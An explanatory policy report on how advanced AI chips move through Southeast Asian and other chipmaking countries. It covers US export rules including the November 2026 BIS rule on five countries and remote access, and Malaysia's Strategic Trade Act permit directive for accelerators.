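# Re-export controls on advanced chips in countries that make semiconductors but not the leading AI accelerators

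## How AI chips pass through countries that do not make them

Re-export controls are laws that require a government permit to send imported goods on to another country. For advanced chips, they mainly apply to AI accelerators, which are built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known accelerators, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them. Since 2022, the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China.

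Many AI accelerators pass through countries that have a semiconductor industry but cannot make these chips themselves, most prominently Malaysia and Singapore. Their governments have to decide which onward shipments need a permit, who checks them, and what to do about traders who lie. Much of the pressure comes from the US government. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning delivery to a user or place other than the one declared.

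### One server's route

NVIDIA, which is based in California, designed the H100, an accelerator launched in 2022, but it owns no chip factories. The *Business* chapter of its February 2026 annual report lists two suppliers that run foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. TSMC makes the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Netherlands and on other tools and chemicals from Japan and the United States.

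The processor needs memory close by. Each H100 of the type in Tübingen carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of vertically stacked memory chips. NVIDIA buys memory from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. In a packaging step called CoWoS, TSMC mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. TSMC does most of this in Taiwan too. The finished accelerator is small enough to carry by hand.

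Server assembly takes the chips through more countries. NVIDIA uses Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand, to assemble its final products. It describes its supply chain as concentrated in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America. Brands such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise also build accelerators into their own servers. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that they sell these servers to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries. An intermediary may be a large distributor or a trading company with a handful of staff. The servers end up in a data centre, which might be in Texas or in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

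Newer accelerators often ship in larger units. NVIDIA now sells whole liquid-cooled racks that each hold 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress put output of the latest model at about 1,000 racks a week, or some 72,000 accelerators. Each rack weighs more than a tonne and needs special plumbing. Older eight-chip H100 servers are probably easier to resell quietly, because they fit on a pallet and run in ordinary air-cooled halls.

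### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

The invoice for a chip and the chip itself often go to different countries. Suppose an American cloud company buys accelerators through a subsidiary in Singapore. NVIDIA bills the subsidiary, but the accelerators fly from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, and the finished servers run in Texas. NVIDIA's accounts list Singapore as the place of sale, even though the chips never pass through Singapore customs.

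Billing chips in one country and shipping them to another is common enough to distort the statistics badly. Fortune (2025) reported that in the quarter that ended in July 2025, NVIDIA earned $10.1 billion from customers invoiced in Singapore, up 80%, for goods that the company described as "almost always shipped elsewhere". Kress said that these sales made up 22% of the quarter's revenue and that customers had centralised their invoicing in Singapore. More than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed there, Kress added, was for customers based in the United States. A senior Singaporean official put physical deliveries to Singapore at under 1% of NVIDIA's revenue, Gao and Hawkins reported, while Fortune gave a range of 1% to 2% in an article on Malaysia's plans for tighter rules.

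NVIDIA has since changed how it reports revenue by location. *Segment Information*, a note to the same annual report, sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and recasts earlier years to match. Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, or more than $23 billion, in the year to January 2025 under the billing method. Under the new method, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China together account for $4.4 billion of that year's revenue, so at least 80% of the Singapore billing was to companies with headquarters elsewhere.

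Revenue data by customer headquarters can also fail to show where accelerators end up, because the buyer is often a server maker. NVIDIA separates direct customers, such as distributors, server manufacturers and some cloud companies, from the indirect customers who buy through them. Two direct customers supplied 36% of its revenue in the year to January 2026. Customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion, and NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, at most about $10 billion, came from end customers elsewhere, whose locations the note does not break down.

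In March 2025, Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, described a case in which Dell and Super Micro servers that may have contained restricted NVIDIA chips went from Singapore to Malaysia. The people who procured the servers were accused of misleading the suppliers about the real users. Shanmugam could not say whether Malaysia was the final destination, and asked the Malaysian and US governments for help finding out. In NVIDIA's new accounts, the chips in such servers would normally count as sales to American companies, since Dell and Super Micro are American. The accounts don't show the questionable sale, which happens one or two transactions later between firms that NVIDIA may never have dealt with. The large Singapore billing figure is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, though the small shipping figure is also poor evidence against it.

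### What each country contributes

Taiwan is treated here as a supplier rather than one of the countries studied, because it fabricates the leading accelerators and its controls apply at the start of the route. The other countries can be roughly grouped by what their own chip industries do.

| Country | Main role | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chip assembly and test; server factories and data centres | 13% of the world's chip assembly, test and packaging |
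| Philippines | Chip assembly and test | Electronics, mostly semiconductors, are over half of goods exports |
| Vietnam | Chip assembly and test | 1% of world assembly and test capacity in 2022, with a forecast of 8–9% by 2032 |
| Singapore | Wafer production; trading and distribution | One in ten of the world's chips; a fifth of its chipmaking equipment |
| India | New entrant in assembly and wafer production | Very small share so far |
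| South Korea | Memory and some advanced logic | About two-thirds of world sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | All of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and materials; memory | About half of the world's chip materials and 30% of its tools |

These shares come from governments and industry bodies, mostly between 2022 and 2025, and they measure different things. Singapore's one-tenth share is of chips, many of them mature and cheap. South Korea's two-thirds share is of revenue and includes memory that Korean firms make in China. The governments of Malaysia and Singapore also use their countries' figures to attract investors. The shares in this section show what each country does, but they are too imprecise to rank the countries.

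Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have smaller chip sectors. Thailand matters mainly for electronics assembly such as Fabrinet's, Indonesia for its data centres and closeness to Singapore, and Brazil for memory packaging and a growing data-centre market.

Malaysia's chip-packaging industry is largely separate from its trade in AI accelerators. Penang's assembly plants mostly package chips for cars, phones and industrial equipment, while the more demanding packaging of accelerators happens in Taiwan. Accelerators reach Malaysia later, either already inside servers or waiting to be installed in them, for the country's server factories and data centres. Customs officers therefore see them among a large volume of ordinary semiconductor shipments that look much the same. The government also risks harm to the local chip industry if a foreign partner decides that its controls are too weak.

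South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan are in a stronger position because each makes something that accelerator factories cannot run without. Each must therefore consider controls on its own exports as well as the passage of other countries' goods.

### Five kinds of movement

Export-control law sets different requirements for different kinds of shipment. An *export* is a shipment of goods out of a country, as when a Taiwanese factory sends servers to a distributor in Singapore. If the distributor takes delivery and then sells those servers to a buyer in Malaysia, the shipment from Singapore to Malaysia is a *re-export*.

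Goods can also pass through a country without anyone there buying them. In *transit*, the cargo stays on the same vessel or aircraft. For example, a cargo plane from Taipei refuels in Singapore and flies on to Jakarta with the servers still aboard. *Transshipment* means moving the cargo to another vessel or aircraft, as when a container of servers is unloaded at Port Klang in Malaysia and another ship takes it to Chennai a few days later. The local authorities may have very little paperwork for such a container, since no local company is importing it and nobody owes duty on it.

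The remaining term, *in-country transfer*, means a change in the end user or end use of goods within one country. For example, a data-centre company in Johor makes an in-country transfer when it sells its servers to another firm in the same industrial park. US law can require a licence for this, and its chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)". Under the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security can also require a licence when a data centre starts, after delivery, to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

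A single shipment can fall under two countries' export laws. When a distributor in Singapore sends servers containing NVIDIA chips to Malaysia, the United States may treat the shipment as a re-export that needs an American licence, while Singapore applies its own permit rules. Approval from one government does not replace approval from the other. The two governments may also define controlled chips differently, so one may require approval when the other does not.

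### How a control list measures a chip

A control list is a government's list of goods that need an export permit because of their technical properties. For chips the central property in US law is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula in the list entry for accelerators, number 3A090:

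TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic calculation in neural networks. Chip makers by convention count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number.

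NVIDIA's datasheet lists the fastest common version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure is "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. US rules count operations without the shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in the February 2025 text. The slower version, which plugs into a standard server slot, has a TPP of about 12,100.

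The formula includes bit length so that a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a chip's speed in a different number format. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, about 990 trillion dense operations per second, and 990 times 16 gives almost the same TPP.

Buyers could get around a limit on total power alone by buying many small chips instead of a few big ones, so the same entry also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. A lower tier of the entry covers weaker data-centre chips, starting from a TPP of 2,400 at moderate density or 1,600 at a density of 3.2.

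Fixed thresholds are weak because engineers can design chips to fall just below them. NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, which put it just outside the lower tier. But it kept fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained AI models. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

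### Catch-all clauses and international commitments

The H20 order was based on a concern that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Many governments have a similar power under a catch-all clause, which lets them require a permit for unlisted goods because of their suspected use or user. For example, a catch-all clause would let Malaysian officials stop an unlisted processor if they learned it was going to a missile laboratory. An exporter can check a chip's datasheet against a control list in minutes, but a catch-all clause depends on someone knowing, or having reason to suspect, who the real customer is, which dishonest intermediaries try to conceal.

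Most national control lists derive from those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that has agreed on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. The US Bureau of Industry and Security revised the US list to match the group's after its December 2015 meeting, in a rule that described the group's purpose as effective export controls on strategic items for the sake of regional and international security. The arrangement is not a binding treaty, and each member implements its decisions through national law. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and India are members. Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are not, although Singapore and Malaysia have modelled their lists on those of members.

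The Wassenaar list is of limited help in controlling AI accelerators. Its measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or longer, the kind that physicists use in simulations. The H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, so the measure misses most of what makes the chip useful for AI. Changing the list requires consensus, so Russia, a member, can block changes. The United States and some allies have worked around this by adopting matching national controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) did so for several semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items. A country that copies only the Wassenaar list will lack these controls and the American thresholds for total processing performance (TPP).

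UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every UN member, including those outside Wassenaar. It requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means to deliver them, out of the hands of non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States must also have effective laws on export, transit, transshipment and re-export. The resolution led some states without such laws to write them, including Malaysia, which passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. A government can use the same permits and inspectors to control accelerators, but because the resolution is about weapons of mass destruction, it does not require the government to stop a server on its way to a Chinese internet company.

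## How US rules follow a chip abroad

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor wants to sell a few H100 servers to a Thai firm in Bangkok. Neither company is American, and the servers will not pass through the United States. The seller still needs a US licence, because US export law applies to goods as well as people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies that law through the Export Administration Regulations, and an item subject to them can remain so however many times it is resold.

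### Three ways into US jurisdiction

Goods made in the United States are the simplest case. A network switch made in Texas is still a US-origin item after a company in Penang buys it second-hand.

BIS applies the *de minimis* test to foreign goods with American parts, exempting products with only a small share of US content. The exporter adds up the value of the US-origin parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own, then divides by the value of the finished product. If the share is above 25%, the product comes under US law. The limit is 10% for Iran and a few other heavily sanctioned countries. A $40,000 machine made in Penang with $6,000 of such parts has a share of 15%, below the usual limit. With $12,000 of such parts, the share is 30% and US law applies to the whole machine.

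The test works badly for accelerators, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and a Taiwanese chip is not a US-origin part. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap by putting a foreign-made item under US law if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, even if the item contains no American parts.

For advanced computing, this rule has two conditions. First, the product must match the control-list entries for accelerators or for computers that contain them, and either it or the major equipment in the plant that made it must be the direct product of listed US technology or software. An H100 easily meets this condition, since TSMC uses American machines to etch its wafers and NVIDIA uses American software to design its chips. The second condition is the destination, which BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* widened in January 2025 to "any location worldwide". BIS has since scrapped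 most of that rule but kept the worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Whether a shipment under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS has changed these requirements repeatedly since 2022.

BIS has no power to search a warehouse in Johor, so its leverage over a foreign company is mostly commercial. If it puts the company on the Entity List, suppliers need a special licence to sell the company goods under US jurisdiction. A server firm that loses access to NVIDIA's products may have little left to sell. When BIS issued its first chip controls, it also made clear that it might tighten restrictions on firms whose governments prevent American end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced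 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The first controls, issued in October 2022, targeted China. They covered chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, so NVIDIA made the A800 and H800, which had slower links, for Chinese customers. A Malaysian company could buy accelerators for its own data centre without a licence, and a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore generally could too.

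BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, dealt with both the slower-link chips and the foreign subsidiaries. It replaced the link-speed test with the present measures of total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. It also widened the licence requirement to cover the countries in BIS's groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). A further requirement applied to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. Under that test, a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it takes delivery.

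In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to the whole world. The rule also required a licence for the weights (the learned parameters) of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Most countries, including Malaysia, fell into a second tier. Ronnie Teo of the *Borneo Post* reported that each would be limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 accelerators for 2025 to 2027. American companies with blanket permission to ship could place no more than 7% of their computing power in any one second-tier country.

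In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This left it unclear whether the headquarters test for the strongest chips still applied, because the rule had moved the test from its old place in the regulations into the new worldwide requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. A year later, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test predated the rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

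The guidance makes ownership research a routine part of selling servers. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, wherever those customers operate. A distributor in Singapore can do this fairly easily for a listed company but will find it hard for a six-month-old trading firm with a nominee director.

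Another change, in January 2026, made licensing depend on a chip's route as well as its buyer. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of direct exports of certain chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, from the United States to China. Re-exports and in-country transfers to D:5 countries or Macau still faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would normally refuse them. A Chinese buyer could therefore have a chance of getting an H200 from the United States but almost no chance of lawfully getting the same chip from Malaysia. The policy favours shipments that US officials can see from the start, but it weakens their argument to Malaysian traders that the chip itself is the danger.

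### A licence requirement for five more countries

BIS made the November 2026 US rule public on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order on terminology, but it covers the same accelerators and servers. The rule formally removes the worldwide licence requirement of the AI Diffusion Rule, restores the older requirement for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

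The requirement applies to shipments to those five countries and to transfers within them. The Johor company from the start of this section would need a licence to sell its servers in Bangkok or to a Malaysian firm in Johor. BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

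A large exclusion removes the licence requirement when the ultimate consignee or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The company that makes the export, re-export or transfer must still report it, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the reporting interval as one month. A Taiwanese server maker can therefore supply an American cloud company's data centre in Johor without a licence, but must wait for BIS to decide on a licence before supplying a Malaysian-owned one next door.

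The exclusion depends on who receives the chips, not who sells them. Under the new rule, sales of the Dell and Super Micro servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia would not have been exempt just because the brands are American.

For an H100 server, the position in the comparison countries is now as follows, leaving aside licence exceptions and suspicious end uses.

| Destination | Locally owned buyer | US-owned buyer | Buyer with a Chinese parent |
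|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence | No licence, but reports | Licence |
| Vietnam | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| India, Philippines, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands | No licence | No licence | Licence |

Vietnam was already covered through Group D:1, and its government has long lobbied the US to remove it. Group D:4, whose members are mostly in the Middle East, did not trigger a licence requirement for any of the comparison countries. The five countries in the last row remain outside the destination-based requirement, but companies there still have to comply with the headquarters test and the rule's new data-centre control.

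### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can train a model on an accelerator it does not possess by renting time on one in Johor, sending its data over the internet and downloading the finished model. For years US export rules did not restrict this. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

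The new control regulates the chips rather than treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered accelerators needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who avoids asking questions can still meet the test. The location of the data centre does not matter, so an operator in Osaka with a big Chinese customer is in the same position as one in Johor. So is an American company's overseas site with such a customer, whatever exclusion applied when the chips arrived.

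If a data centre takes on such customers only after delivery, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get the licence, even if that party had no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the licence requirement by building the accelerators into a larger foreign-made system because, according to Morrison Foerster, the *de minimis* exemption is unavailable once someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

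"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, added up across the chips to which the customers have access. The fastest common H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer up to 757 of these chips without crossing the threshold. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw roughly one megawatt. For NVIDIA's GB200, a later accelerator with a TPP of about 40,000, the limit is 300 chips, or a little over four of the company's 72-chip racks. Because the threshold is fixed, fewer machines will be needed to reach it as chips improve.

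A company just below the threshold could have 757 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, these would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations, the size named in the AI Diffusion Rule. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. That is about five months on 757 chips. The threshold looks low for the largest training runs but fairly high for a capable model of two years ago. It also limits companies' ability to run models for large numbers of users, which BIS names as a concern alongside training.

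Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast chips can compute, not how much computation they do over time. A Chinese firm that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 45 times as much computation as one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second rental exceeds 12 million TPP.

The limit applies to a customer's total across *linked data centres*, so an operator cannot stay under it just by spreading the customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and 400 more on the Indonesian island of Batam, each site supplies 6.3 million TPP. The operator needs a licence if the sites work as one system, because the total is then 12.7 million, but it may not need one if they are separate. A shared owner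 is presumably not enough to link two sites, but most cloud companies connect their sites because customers want backups and spare capacity.

BIS is less clear about how to count several customers, referring in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, they exceed the threshold together but not individually. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

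Commercial recommender systems, the models that pick the next video on a social media app or the next product in an online shop, are exempt because BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". According to EconoTimes, the computing must serve only recommender systems and must be reported. The exemption spares a large, ordinary business, but the same H100s can also train a language model. To rely on the exemption honestly, an operator has to know what its customers are running, and cloud companies generally promise not to inspect their customers' workloads.

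Two press accounts misreported the rule's timing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the rule on 16 November as already in effect, three days before it was. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences. The 90 days, which end on 17 February 2027, apply only to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before the rule was published. Operators that continue without a licence after that date "face future export restrictions". Sellers to the five countries have no such period, although a separate clause gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive.

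### The choice of countries

BIS calls the risk of diversion in the five countries "unacceptable", but the rule's summary gives no country-by-country evidence. The public evidence for Singapore and Malaysia includes the Dell and Super Micro servers and the Singapore company Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. ABC News reports that Megaspeed also rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region to Chinese companies. This combination is probably the best argument for controlling both shipments and large rentals, because Chinese customers could use whichever route was left uncontrolled.

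The case for listing Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is weaker. Indonesia's data centres and Thailand's electronics assemblers create opportunities for diversion, but they are not evidence that it has happened. Brazil is far from the suspected Southeast Asian routes. US officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, but without it a Brazilian company cannot know what its government would have to do to get Brazil off the list.

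A wider objection is that smugglers can switch countries faster than the United States can list them. A trader who used a shell company in Kuala Lumpur can register another in Manila, since the Philippines still has no destination-based requirement. The Secretary of Commerce can add the Philippines, but only after someone notices. The data-centre control is less exposed to this problem because it applies in every foreign country. It appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, where supplying a chip to a new user is not an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer as the regulations define them, so a Chinese firm that cannot rent 800 H100s in Johor might be able to rent them in Virginia.

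The exclusion for American companies has a security rationale, because a large American cloud company has much to lose from a violation and US prosecutors can reach its managers. But it also exposes BIS to the complaint that it is protecting American business. A well-run Malaysian operator has to apply for licences however good its record is, and each delay helps an American rival that only files reports. BIS could have based the exclusion on inspections or past compliance, but it chose nationality because that is quicker to check.

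Some of the doubts concern how the administration made the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department did not consult the public beforehand. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it skip the usual notice and comment and rules out most ordinary court review.

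The legal basis for the data-centre control is more open to challenge. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", but for 17 years it had told companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, and the House has passed his bill to make them apply. An operator facing a penalty could cite that bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power. BIS would probably answer that it has always been able to set conditions on what people do with a controlled chip. That seems right for new shipments, but it is harder to accept for a chip that arrived lawfully in 2024 and has been rented to a Chinese customer ever since. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about such earlier deployments as "significant but contestable".

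Support in Congress is nevertheless strong. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomes the rule as an "important step", and senators are considering bills to track chips and to let Congress review licences for sales to China. A Southeast Asian government that waits for the rule to end could face a stricter replacement from Congress.

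### Penalties for countries that tolerate evasion

Most export penalties fall on companies, but the November 2026 rule also contains a warning to governments. The Commerce Department will monitor "for countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower standing for those countries in the US export-control system. The foreign firms and individuals involved could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

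These sanctions are possible but not automatic, and the summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. Washington could see tolerance in a government that fails to pass a law, passes one but never prosecutes, or prosecutes and loses. Singapore is discussing the rule's scope with US officials, and Malaysia has pointed to the permits it already requires.

The same rule also tightens checks on foundries and packaging plants that handle advanced chips for designers in the newly listed countries. Import restrictions would be the most serious threat for a country like Malaysia, whose packaging plants sell many ordinary chips to American customers. A tariff or ban on those chips would hurt factories in Penang because of a server trader's actions in Kuala Lumpur. Lowering the country's export-control status would have a slower effect, since local companies would lose licence exceptions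 and need American permission for more of the equipment and software they buy.

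## National permit laws: Malaysia's AI chip directive and its counterparts

Malaysia has its own permit requirement for AI accelerators. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) introduced it on 14 July 2025, sixteen months before the November 2026 US rule. MITI announced in a press statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that all such shipments now needed a permit. The directive it issued the same day is much narrower, applying only when the exporter knows or suspects that the chips are connected to weapons of mass destruction.

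### The directive step by step

MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers the export, transit and transshipment of chips that meet thresholds in an annex. These are the US thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, including the lower tier for weaker data-centre chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the chip category, 3U090, mirrors the US entry 3A090. A second category, 4U090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips.

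These limits cover the H100 by a wide margin. They also cover NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, because the exemption for chips not meant for data centres stops at 4,800. The H20 falls just outside them, since MITI copied the American numbers but not the later US order on memory bandwidth.

The directive rests on the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the version that the government put to Parliament, prohibits shipping a "strategic item" out of or through Malaysia without a permit. The minister lists these items in the official gazette. Section 12, the catch-all clause, covers "unlisted items" that might be used in weapons of mass destruction. The Strategic Trade Controller, a MITI official, administers both provisions.

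An exporter who meets the directive's test must notify MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment. If the secretariat approves the shipment, the exporter applies for a permit. Under the bill, officials can attach conditions to a permit and later suspend or revoke it. One ground for revoking it is the national interest, which the minister defines and no court may review.

MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* states that the rules also apply in free zones, the fenced-off areas where goods can be held duty-free. The Malaysian act defines "transit" more broadly than usual, to include cargo that changes vessels. The definition excludes foreign ships and aircraft that are only passing through under international law.

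A permit application must include a re-export licence from the "originating countries" and the manufacturer's export-control classification. This makes American approval part of the Malaysian procedure, though MITI's form requires the US licence only "if applicable". The directive applies to chips from any country, including China, so it covers NVIDIA's accelerators, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Read literally, the press statement's phrase "of US origin" would exclude those made in Taiwan.

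An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million, a little under $5 million at 2025 exchange rates. These maximums are halved for people who did not know they were acting unlawfully.

The original penalties were harsher because the 2010 bill set the same figures as minimums. A court had to give even an unwitting offender at least five years in prison or a fine of at least RM5 million. Parliament turned the minimums into maximums in 2017. In *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*, a presentation to companies, Yusof (2017), then the Strategic Trade Controller, argued that the change followed international practice and might attract foreign investment. The amendment also lets officials settle an offence for up to half the maximum fine if the public prosecutor consents (Conventus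 Law, 2017).

### Who has to notify

Suppose a trader in Kuala Lumpur sells ten H100 servers to a private hospital group in Jakarta and has no reason to doubt the buyer. The trader needs a permit under MITI's press statement but doesn't have to do anything under the directive. Under the guideline, the trader must submit an assessment form 30 days ahead, solely because the chips meet the technical specification, and wait for an email about whether a permit is necessary.

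The difference comes from the directive's knowledge test. A person must notify only if they know, or have "reasonable grounds to suspect", that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The act defines a restricted activity as any activity that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people engaged in such activities. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion need not notify anyone. It leaves open whether MITI would ask for notification in every case anyway, though the guideline suggests that it does.

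A court would probably side with a trader who skipped the form, because the penalties are for breaking section 12 and a guideline cannot add an offence to an act of Parliament. But section 12 also applies when officials have informed the exporter that an item may go to a restricted activity. If the secretariat replies to the form with such a warning, the exporter has a duty it may not have had before. Smugglers have an obvious reason not to send the form, though careful companies will.

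MITI has tried to involve more freight forwarders. In MITI's *Announcements* (2025), the secretariat told them that the directive gave them "a legal liability" to ensure compliance. It invited them to a 40-seat, one-day workshop in October 2025, run jointly with the US State Department. The guideline lists warning signs, including shell companies as buyers, large orders from newly founded firms, and orders for more chips than a data centre seems to need.

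MITI could have removed the knowledge test. A month after the chip directive, it issued *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025) on isocyanates, chemicals that have uses in missiles as well as in foam and paint. There the Controller "informs" traders that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity, and on that basis requires a permit from anyone who ships them. A similar directive on accelerators would have matched the press statement, but for chips MITI reused the wording of a December 2024 directive on ball bearings. It withdrew the isocyanate directive in May 2026, so none of its published directives on goods now takes the stricter form.

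Two details of the drafting could also help a defendant. First, the bill's catch-all clause applies only if the exporter "knows or has reason to believe" that the item is for weapons use. The directive instead uses "reasonable grounds to suspect", a phrase from the bill's clause on brokers, and suspicion is usually easier to prove than belief. Second, the catch-all clause requires notification only for exports, while the directive also requires it for transit and transshipment. A prosecutor could respond that the bill's penalty provisions mention all three, but a case about a container at Port Klang could still depend on this difference unless Parliament has since amended the clause.

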